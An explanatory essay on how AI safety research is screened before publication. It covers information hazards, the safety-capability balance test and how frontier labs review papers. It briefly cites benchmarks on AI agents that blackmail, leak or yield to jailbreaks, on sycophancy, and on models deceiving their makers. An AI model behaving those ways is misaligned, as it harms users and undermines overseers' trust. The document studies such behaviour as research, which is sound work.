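# How AI Safety Research Is Screened Before Publication, and Whether the Same Criteria Could Govern Sharing Between Rival States

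## What is screened, and what can a screen decide?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm. Researchers test what models can do, train them to act as their makers intend, and look for ways to detect misbehaviour or make systems harder to abuse. Most of this work appears, like other computer science, in papers that anyone can read, often with code attached. Some appears late, only in part, or not at all, because somebody decided that full publication would be unwise. Pre-publication screening is any procedure for deciding whether and how to release a piece of research.

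Screening conflicts with a strong norm of openness in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed to AI researchers' backlash against a closed-access journal and to leading conferences' growing demands for code and data. Openness spreads the benefits of research and lets scientists build on each other's results. Yet labs often leave out the models, data or code that others would need to reproduce their work, mostly for practical or commercial reasons. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, respondents thought the field should encourage sharing these but not require it.

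Even research aimed at safety needs a screen, because others can use its findings for purposes the researchers did not intend. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle this problem, calls progress dual-use when the same information can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Dual-use safety research sets out to make AI safer, but its results can also advance capabilities or assist harm. Much safety work is almost inevitably dual-use, because nobody can show that a defence holds without knowing a good deal about the attack.

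### How publishing safety research can do harm

Release can do harm by advancing general capabilities, by helping someone misuse a system, or by exposing sensitive information.

General capabilities are how well a model does typical tasks such as reasoning, coding or planning. Safety work sometimes raises them as a side effect, which is called capability spillover or, in Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a "capabilities externality". Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves both its performance and its conduct. Spillover is not obviously harmful, because Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that a more intelligent model may avoid failures more easily, though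 it may just as easily act destructively or serve a malicious user. Anyone who calls a spillover harmful is therefore assuming that the extra capability will arrive before people know how to handle it.

Misuse is more direct. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how fragile AI search engines are, measuring, among other things, how the choice of platform and the volume of posts affect what those engines cite. Both manipulators and defenders could use these measurements. The researchers published them, arguing that companies already sell this kind of manipulation and that defenders have more to learn from them, but withheld the templates for generating the content.

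Sensitive information is different because the danger need not involve AI. Bucknall and colleagues point out that estimating what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require in-depth knowledge of that infrastructure. A thorough report would pass some of this knowledge on to its readers, including any who want to attack the infrastructure without AI.

The remedy depends on the type of harm. An editor can cut the details of vulnerable sites from a report on infrastructure without changing its conclusion. Cutting passages from a paper on a training method does much less to limit spillover, because the same method makes the model both safer and more capable.

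### Information hazards and differential development

Much of the vocabulary of screening comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard (often shortened to infohazard) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the specifics. The thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb was an idea hazard, because a competent team could work out the rest. Merely showing that something is possible can also prompt others to pursue it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous fact that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it. Redacting details therefore addresses data hazards but not idea hazards, and the fact that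 something is already in the literature doesn't show that repeating it is safe. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable.

The same philosopher had already proposed differential technological development in 2002, arguing that probably nobody can permanently prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. They should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before the means to make biological weapons. On this view, an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless it is made by a country one considers responsible. Hendrycks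 and Mazeika apply the idea to AI when they ask safety researchers to show that a method improves safety relative to general capabilities.

An information hazard is a reason to hesitate over a paper, but hazards are so common that a screener who stopped at every one would publish very little. Under differential development, a paper with some hazard may still be worth releasing if it moves protection forward faster than danger. Making that comparison well requires accurate estimates of both effects.

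### The five parts of a screen

Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that the AI community had to answer at least five questions about publication: what the release options are, when to use each, what process to use for deciding, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it all. Their questions can be adapted to describe any screen by its criterion, its default, its decision-maker, its options, and how open it is to outside checking.

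The criterion is the question a screener asks about a piece of research, and answering it can take measurement or judgement. Google's public position in 2019, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, relied on judgement. Case by case, reviewers weighed the risk and scale of benefit against the downside, and considered the nature and uniqueness of the work and the options for mitigation. No criterion applied to one paper at a time can catch everything. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a companion paper on machine-made audio, video, images and text, describes a "composition problem", in which two harmless-looking results combine into something dangerous, and a "slow drip problem", in which research advances in steps so small that no single step is the obvious place to stop.

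The default is what happens to a result if nobody makes a case either way, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a different outcome. Wasil and colleagues give the main argument for leaning towards secrecy under deep uncertainty, which is that disclosure can be irreversible, while a lab that has kept a result private can still publish it later. But delay also does harm that cannot be undone. As Wasil and colleagues point out, outside safety researchers cannot find the flaws in work they have not seen. A decision to withhold will also be reversed only if somebody reviews it.

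The researcher alone, colleagues, a standing committee, or outsiders may decide what to publish, and each has a bias. Bostrom observes that scholars tend to think their own field deserves promotion, which is a reason to bring in less prejudiced outsiders. Companies gain commercially from publishing, because papers attract investors and talented staff, but also from keeping valuable methods to themselves. Wasil and colleagues recommend review boards that draw on a lab's own safety and security teams. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, would normally require at least one reviewer with no part in the study and one external expert. Whoever sits on it, a committee controls only its own organisation's results, and Ovadya and Whittlestone warn of "defectors" who publish or pursue what others have agreed to leave alone.

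The options are wider than yes or no. A screener can publish, delay, redact, share with a few, or withhold. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort such choices by content, timing and distribution. A team might release a paper but not its code, for instance, or wait for a fixed date, or hold back until someone else reproduces the result, or give access only to applicants it has approved. Navaie arranges similar choices as a ladder with four levels:

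- public release of code, data and results, as far as the law permits;
- public release with dangerous details redacted and the reason logged;
- controlled access for vetted outsiders, such as a team trying to replicate the work;
- delayed release, with the existence of the work and the reason for delay made public at once.

The ladder has no level for permanent silence. Even at its most restrictive, the outside world learns that something exists.

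Partial release is already common, though not always as the result of a screen. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for offensive hacking and found that half had released their source code or prompts. The papers that released this material were more likely to acknowledge its dual-use character (70%) than those that withheld it (44%). Missing code is therefore poor evidence that anyone weighed the risk. It may reflect caution, commercial interest or neglect.

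That ambiguity makes the last part, whether outsiders can check the decision, especially important. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that labs could use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. That worry has some recent support. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is legitimate, but it is a different reason from public safety, and a reader who sees only a gap in a report cannot tell which reason produced it.

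Navaie proposes a public log of every restriction, listing the level applied, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering, and the names of those who signed. This looks workable for data hazards but fits idea hazards badly. When the danger lies in knowing that something can be done, an informative log entry may reveal it. Screeners then have to write vaguer entries, which outsiders can check less thoroughly.

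### Papers and models

Screening a paper is a separate decision from releasing a model, although public debate often conflates the two. A paper conveys knowledge, such as how a method works or what an experiment found. Releasing a model gives people a working system, either as a service that the developer can monitor and switch off or as a file that users can run themselves. Someone who could never have built the model from a paper may be able to do harm with it once it is released. A paper may help a rival developer who has no use for the model itself.

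The confusion between screening research and restricting a model's release goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious applications, but published a paper describing it. Some researchers supported the decision, while critics called it futile or a bid for publicity. Later that year, OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* drew on the episode to discuss publication norms for the whole field, including both staged release (putting out successively stronger versions) and internal review of research. The tools for screening papers and models do overlap, and a project whose paper comes with a trained model may need a decision on each.

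The most prominent cases of 2026 concern the release of models, not papers. In September, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on staff who doubted that their companies' unreleased systems were fit for release. Neither case shows what those companies would do with a paper on how to make such a system safer, since a lab could reasonably withhold the model and publish the paper, or sell access to the model and keep the paper private.

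### Four kinds of screen and their defaults

Four kinds of screen for research are in use or under discussion. The safety-capability balance test compares a method's effect on safety with its effect on general capabilities. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, run internal publication reviews, in which their own staff must approve each paper. Some nonprofits that work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) have adopted nondisclosure by default. The fourth is publication by default with recorded exceptions.

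| Kind of screen | Default |
|---|---|
| Safety-capability balance test | None: researchers measure and report both effects, with no rule on publication |
| Internal publication review at frontier labs | The paper stays inside until staff approve its release |
| Nondisclosure by default at alignment nonprofits | The result stays inside unless someone decides to release it |
| Publication by default with recorded exceptions | The result comes out unless reviewers approve a restriction and record it |

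## How does the safety-capability balance test work?

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the balance test to catch capability spillover, which readers cannot see from a safety score alone. Authors who claim to have improved safety should also report how their method affected general capabilities, so that readers can judge the two effects together.

### Two measurements and a comparison

Researchers first choose a metric for the safety goal and measure how much their method improves it. For example, anomaly detection tries to spot inputs unlike those a model saw in training. A common metric is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal input. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

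They then measure how the method affects correlates of general capabilities, which are ordinary performance scores that tend to rise as models get better overall. Examples include accuracy at labelling photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and reward in Atari video games. Hendrycks and Mazeika want to know whether the method "can be used to increase general capabilities", not only whether it did so in the researchers' own experiment.

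The last step is to compare the two effects. In their view, safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. More cautious researchers can apply a stricter version, which requires the method to improve safety while barely changing general capabilities.

They illustrate the difference with three imaginary models on a chart of safety against general capabilities. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on safety and the same on capabilities, while model C scores higher on both. B is the clearer improvement, because nobody can tell from the safety score alone whether C leaves people better off. They don't call C harmful, and they think humanity will eventually need greater capabilities.

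A second chart plots the ImageNet accuracy of real image classifiers against their anomaly detection performance. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better. Training a more accurate classifier therefore tends to raise its anomaly detection score, and a researcher could report this as safety progress even though the model is no safer than expected from its accuracy. Other methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy, and these do shift the balance toward safety.

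Some safety goals, such as truthfulness, mix the two effects from the outset. A model can become more truthful by being right more often, by matching its confidence to how often it is right (calibration), or by asserting only what it holds to be true (honesty). Being right more often is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika steer safety researchers towards the other two. A post that Hendrycks co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* applies the same reasoning to whole research areas, estimating how much progress in each would help general capabilities. It estimates that progress on honesty would help them little, but adds that lie detectors could uncover knowledge a model has but does not normally show, which developers might use to draw out more advanced behaviour.

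### The X-Risk Sheet

In an appendix, Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their ideas into a questionnaire for authors called the X-Risk Sheet. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Eight of the fifteen questions are about how the work might make advanced AI safer, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for doubts and clarifications.

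Two of the six balance questions need written answers. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, then name a way it could hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The other four are checkboxes. Authors tick the first if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, and the second if it helps with any of a long list of general goals, including reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions. They tick the third if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in humans, and the fourth if the safety gain comes along with, or because of, a gain in capabilities. No single answer determines whether the work reduces existential risk.

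None of these questions requires a number. Under the guidance for the first written answer, it is enough to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable spillover. An author can therefore complete the whole sheet without making either of the test's two measurements. This makes the sheet usable for more kinds of research but much weaker as evidence.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, in which a network trains on images that an attacker has altered to fool it. The method made classifiers harder to fool, but it also lowered their accuracy on normal images and made training considerably more expensive. This is a very good result by the standard of the balance test. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also ticked the box for competitive pressure, because developers who use the method give up performance, and they acknowledged that most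 real-world image classifiers do not use it. A method can pass the strict version of the test because it reduces performance, and then protect few people because few developers will accept that loss.

### Why a literal ratio breaks down

Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they introduce the phrase with "so to speak", and it is best not to take it literally. The numbers in the following example are invented.

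An image classifier has an anomaly-detection score of 70 and an accuracy of 76%. One team adds a separate detector, which raises the anomaly score to 80 and leaves accuracy unchanged. Another team changes the pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. This also raises the anomaly score to 80, but it raises accuracy to 80% as well.

For the new pretraining, the gain in safety divided by the gain in accuracy is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5. For the separate detector, the ratio is 10 ÷ 0, which is undefined, even though the detector is the clearer success. Measured accuracy is rarely exactly unchanged, but tiny changes produce extreme ratios. If a rerun showed accuracy up by 0.1 points, the detector's ratio would be 100, and if it showed accuracy down by 0.1 points, the ratio would be −100.

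The ratio also depends on the units. If the second team described its accuracy gain as a cut in errors from 24% of images to 20%, a reduction of about 17%, the ratio would be about 0.6 instead of 2.5 for the same model and result.

Dividing the scores instead of the gains removes the zero but can reverse the result. Suppose a third team trains a larger model, which scores 72 on anomalies and 79% on accuracy. Safety divided by accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.91, so the balance seems slightly worse. Guessing would score 50 on anomalies, however, so it would be reasonable to count only the points above 50. The ratio then rises from 20 ÷ 76 (0.26) to 22 ÷ 79 (0.28).

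Distance from the trend line works better. Suppose that among existing classifiers each extra point of accuracy has come with 1.5 extra points of anomaly detection, and that the starting model sits on this line. Then

expected anomaly score = 70 + 1.5 × (accuracy − 76),

and a method improves the balance if the actual score is higher than the expected one.

| Invented case | Anomaly score | Accuracy | Ratio of gains | Expected anomaly score | Distance from trend |
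|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70 | 76% | none | 70 | 0 |
| Separate detector | 80 | 76% | 10 ÷ 0 | 70 | +10 |
| New pretraining | 80 | 80% | 2.5 | 76 | +4 |
| Larger model | 72 | 79% | 0.7 | 74.5 | −2.5 |

The separate detector now ranks higher, as it should, and the larger model is less safe than expected for its accuracy. This reading still works when accuracy stays the same or falls. Switching from percentages to fractions shrinks every distance in proportion, but a method above the line stays above it. This reading also matches the ImageNet chart, where the trend across ordinary models shows what safety would have been by default.

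Measuring distance from a trend line requires scores from many comparable models rather than a single before-and-after comparison, and the choice of models can move the line. The distance also doesn't show whether accuracy itself rose, which a cautious screener would want to know. The new pretraining beats the trend by four points and so improves the balance, but it fails the strict version of the test because it also raised accuracy by four points.

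### Which safety scores rise with capability anyway

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) drew such trends for a wide range of safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Hendrycks and Mazeika were co-authors. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting a capability gain as a safety advance.

The researchers first built a capability score. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results on each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most between models. This sum is a model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, which means that models good at one benchmark were generally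 good at the others.

Next they took each safety benchmark, flipped its scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared its ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 100% if they agree completely, zero if they have nothing to do with each other, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. A selection of their results for chat models:

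| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
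| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to help researchers study how people can supervise systems more able than themselves. Its correlation with capability was 77.7%, about what one would expect from a capability test.

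The most instructive case is calibration, where two metrics for the same property gave opposite answers. On a general knowledge test, calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score, another standard metric, had one of 95.5%. The algebra explains why. Let c be the confidence a model states and p the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. Then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

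Only the first of the Brier score's two terms, the squared calibration error, measures calibration. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model wrongly appears much better calibrated. Whoever picks the safety metric may therefore decide the outcome of the test.

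The test can also mislead when safety and capability are negatively correlated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. On a benchmark like that, the trend line slopes downwards, and distance from it overstates a method's safety benefit. Suppose models normally lose one point of safety for each point of accuracy they gain (these numbers are also invented). A method that raises accuracy by four points and lowers safety by two would land two points above the trend, so it would improve the balance while making the model less safe. Reporting the change in safety alongside the distance is enough to reveal this.

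Ren and colleagues assessed benchmarks, so a method may still improve safety even if it was tested on a benchmark that correlates highly with capability. They grant that the Brier score may isolate calibration if researchers use it to compare techniques on a single model, and much safety work does hold the model constant. But they doubt that this convention will last, because once a safety metric becomes popular, the easiest way to improve scores on it is to improve the model. In research on corrupted images, early metrics controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. One part of BBQ, a test of social bias, has a 76.8% correlation with capability. Its creators presented that part as ordinary question answering, for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a safety measure.

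These correlations also depend on how developers train their models, so they can't be read as facts about the benchmarks alone. Developers tend to release more capable models later, after they have learned more about safety training, so some of the correlation may come from better safety work. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the large negative correlation for biosecurity would shrink or change sign even if the questions stayed the same.

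### Newer models

*Safetywashing* covers models from 2024 and earlier, and it recommends rechecking the correlations as training methods change. Nobody seems to have repeated the full analysis on models from 2025 and 2026. The closest work is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which audits four benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. The audit covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by averaging scores on a general knowledge test and GPQA, which had once counted as a safety benchmark.

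The link with capability again depended on the metric. One benchmark, R-Judge, has models label records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. When Wang and colleagues scored models on both kinds of record, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 (1 is complete agreement). When they counted only how often models correctly labeled safe records, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 on the first nine models they tried.

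Other correlations also changed as more models were added. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44, but on a panel of 40 the correlation was only −0.16. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the panel grew from 21 models to 41. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, which is itself a reason to be cautious about screening papers with a trend line fitted to twenty models. The audit also initially showed a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when the sample grew to eighteen.

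They also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety across developers. This is mildly encouraging for the balance test, which would have little to measure if capability determined how safe a model could be. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, cites preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If that holds up, downward-sloping trends will be common.

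### Objections and replies

Some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, so researchers might need to advance capabilities in order to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require this, that capabilities research is hardly neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build more capable models. This is good advice for someone choosing a project, but it helps a screener with a finished paper less, because the capability gain has already happened and the only remaining question is who should learn of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt the related argument that a well-meaning organisation must build powerful AI before others do. They think it is highly doubtful that an organisation could keep a large lead over the whole field, and that the resources might do more good in safety research.

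A more damaging objection is that authors can measure only the method in front of them, while others will later modify it, combine it with other methods and scale it up. In the devil's advocate answer on the adversarial training sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They still left the boxes on general tasks and general goals empty, partly because that improvement was not part of the paper and partly because they saw little room for further gains. That is a defensible way to assess one paper's contribution, but a screener wants to know what will happen after release. The wording of the second measurement, whether a method *can be used* to raise capabilities, is closer to what a screener needs. Authors could apply it by seriously trying to raise capabilities with their own method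 before they publish, though they could not try every combination that somebody else might think of.

The balance test is also hard to apply to theory, because a proof, or a paper describing a way future systems might deceive their makers, doesn't improve any score and so leaves nothing to compare. Hendrycks and Mazeika intend their two measurements for empirical research, and a theorist can still complete the sheet in words. But Ren and colleagues give a strong reason to distrust such answers. For several research areas, they wrote out plausible arguments both for and against the work being separate from capabilities, then checked the correlations and concluded that the arguments had been a poor guide. They accept that speculation is useful for spotting possible failures early. The test has to rely on opinion for some work outside theory too. Ren and colleagues left out research on making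 models' inner workings understandable because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Authors usually apply the test to their own work. They choose the safety metric, choose which capabilities to check, and fill in the sheet, and Ren and colleagues point out that a safety label can help with public relations and grant applications. Authors also have wide scope to choose measures that flatter their work. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues showed that a model which called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on the headline metric, ahead of five of the 21 real models they tested. The best defence of the test is that a written claim with numbers gives reviewers something more specific to dispute than a vague assurance that the work is about safety. But this helps little unless reviewers rerun the measurements or at least choose some of the capability tests themselves.

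Finally, the two measurements deal only with spillover. A paper might present a defence for chatbots together with the attacks it stops. It could leave every capability score unchanged and pass even the strict version of the test, while giving readers working attacks on undefended systems. Authors could mention this in answer to the devil's advocate question, but no box on the sheet covers it. The test would also miss sensitive information about a power grid or a hospital network.

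### Who has used it

Organisers and funders have adopted the idea behind the test more than the test itself. The *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, held alongside a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risks or about strategies to reduce them. The announcement did not require an X-Risk Sheet or a capability measurement.

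SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes, came closer. *USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", because the organisers wanted to encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general advances. The competition opened in March 2024, a few months before *Safetywashing* introduced a way to check whether a benchmark met that condition.

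The US National Science Foundation has drawn a similar distinction in its funding. In the synopsis of *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for grant proposals, it told applicants that ensuring safety takes more than improving accuracy and efficiency. That rules out the crudest form of safetywashing, in which the only argument that a model is safer is that it performs better.

All three schemes apply either before the work exists or after its authors have decided to show it to others, so none of them determines whether a finished paper should be published.

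## How do frontier labs decide which research to publish?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI lab) all review research before releasing it, but none has published its full criteria. Outsiders know about the reviews from brief official statements, departing employees, and journalists citing mostly anonymous sources.

A lab may hold a paper back because the results could help someone do harm, or could advance capabilities before people know how to handle them. It may also keep a useful method from competitors for commercial advantage. Or it may want to protect its reputation, if the results make its products look unsafe or its industry look harmful. The same staff can weigh all these concerns in a single review.

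### Anthropic

In March 2023, Anthropic published a statement of its views on AI safety that divided its research into three types. The company generally did not publish capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at tasks in general. It generally published its work on alignment capabilities, meaning new ways of training models to behave well, and on alignment science, meaning efforts to understand models and check whether the training succeeds.

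One reader objected that these categories were too coarse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback counted as alignment work but also made models more valuable commercially. People elsewhere had also used research on models' inner workings, which counted as alignment science, to design a more efficient kind of model. An Anthropic employee replied that the company did not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of advancing capabilities or speeding up the field, and it had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases.

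This is the same comparison as in the balance test, but Anthropic has never indicated that its reviewers measure either side. It also has not disclosed who conducts the infohazard review, what makes a case difficult, or how many papers the review has stopped. The staff member thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish. That is a fair reason to withhold particular topics, since an adversary could use a list of them to decide where to look, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of papers reviewed or the seniority of the reviewers.

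It is unclear whether the procedure still works this way in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main public document on managing dangerous capabilities, has sections on publishing and redacting risk reports and on choosing outsiders to review them, but none on research papers. On a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks, such as AI that does AI research by itself. This fits the 2023 account but doesn't confirm that the infohazard review still exists.

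Anthropic publishes some results that reflect badly on its own products. In *AI Politics 13*, the social scientist Saunders mentions a study of people who let the company's model, Claude, make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. In another study, junior engineers who used Claude to write code finished tasks only slightly faster and understood the work less well afterwards. Saunders also notes that publishing bad news is part of Anthropic's brand. A company that markets itself as careful can gain from an embarrassing paper, so these studies are weaker evidence of disinterested review than they would be from a company with a different image.

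### OpenAI

When OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, it was publishing most of its research, but it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. So the Charter gives a reason to withhold capabilities research and a reason to release safety research, but doesn't say what to do with a paper that is both. It doesn't mention competition or reputation as reasons to publish less.

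GPT-2 was the first prominent test. OpenAI released it in stages, starting in February 2019 with the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers who studied questions such as how credible people found the model's writing. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

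OpenAI's chief executive now calls the concern "a misplaced worry" (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*), though one that led the company to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. The harmless outcome doesn't prove that nine months of caution were unreasonable, because nobody knew in February how people would use the model. The decision was also remarkably open by later standards. OpenAI announced what it was holding back, explained why, and released the rest in stages that anyone could follow.

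In March 2023, OpenAI disclosed far less than it had four years earlier. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used, the make-up of the training data and the training method. The report cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said at the time that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. Insiders have rarely ranked a lab's reasons for withholding information in public, and readers could not have ranked these two from the report alone.

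Later disputes at OpenAI have been more about reputation than hazard. Fortune (2024) reported that before the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, he had criticised board member Helen Toner over a paper. The paper, which she co-wrote at Georgetown University, compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. OpenAI's internal review had no authority over it, but employees would almost certainly have understood that published criticism of the company was unwelcome.

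Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, after leading its policy research and then a team on readiness for more advanced AI. He said in a farewell post that it had become difficult to publish on every subject he considered important, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He also accepted that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and mentioned that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing policies. The company therefore has written rules, or had them then, but the criteria are not public.

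The most detailed accusations concern economic research. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which quotes the Wired article. OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. Landymore's *Closed Book* describes a message in which Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, urged staff to build solutions.

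The New York Times followed in April 2026 with a report by Jasmine Sun, which Saunders summarises. Anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's lobbying, had stopped or sidelined five lines of research: AI's environmental impact, the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on users' career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane did not deny giving some kinds of research lower priority. On the record, he compared the company's preference to favouring applied physics over theoretical physics. The sources said OpenAI would not release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

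That rule would be a poor way to screen safety research, since a good deal of it consists of finding problems that nobody can yet solve. However, these accounts concern economic and social research, and there is also evidence against them. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* commits the company to identifying where AI is changing the economy and sharing the data widely. OpenAI economists have also put 18% of jobs at high near-term risk from AI, a finding discussed in National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. A company trying to hide all bad news would not have released that figure. This evidence does not rule out the narrower complaint that managers with an interest in the answer could stop a project before it produced anything to review, which no screen for finished papers would catch.

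### Google DeepMind

Google's publication rules caused a public dispute before OpenAI's did. In 2020 the company introduced a "sensitive topics" review that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as analysing faces and emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or politics. That December, Reuters reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers who had written a paper on content recommendation systems to take care to strike a positive tone.

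The same month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Gebru and many colleagues saw the demand as censorship. Every research organisation needs some quality control, which makes a complaint about quality like Dean's a convenient explanation for a decision made on other grounds. Outsiders could not see the exchange between authors and reviewers, which might have shown whether quality was the real reason.

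Google DeepMind's current approach is known mainly from an April 2025 Financial Times article. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The article, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), reported that "strategic" papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had to wait six months. Two people said that researchers often needed to convince several staff members that a paper deserved publication. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models.

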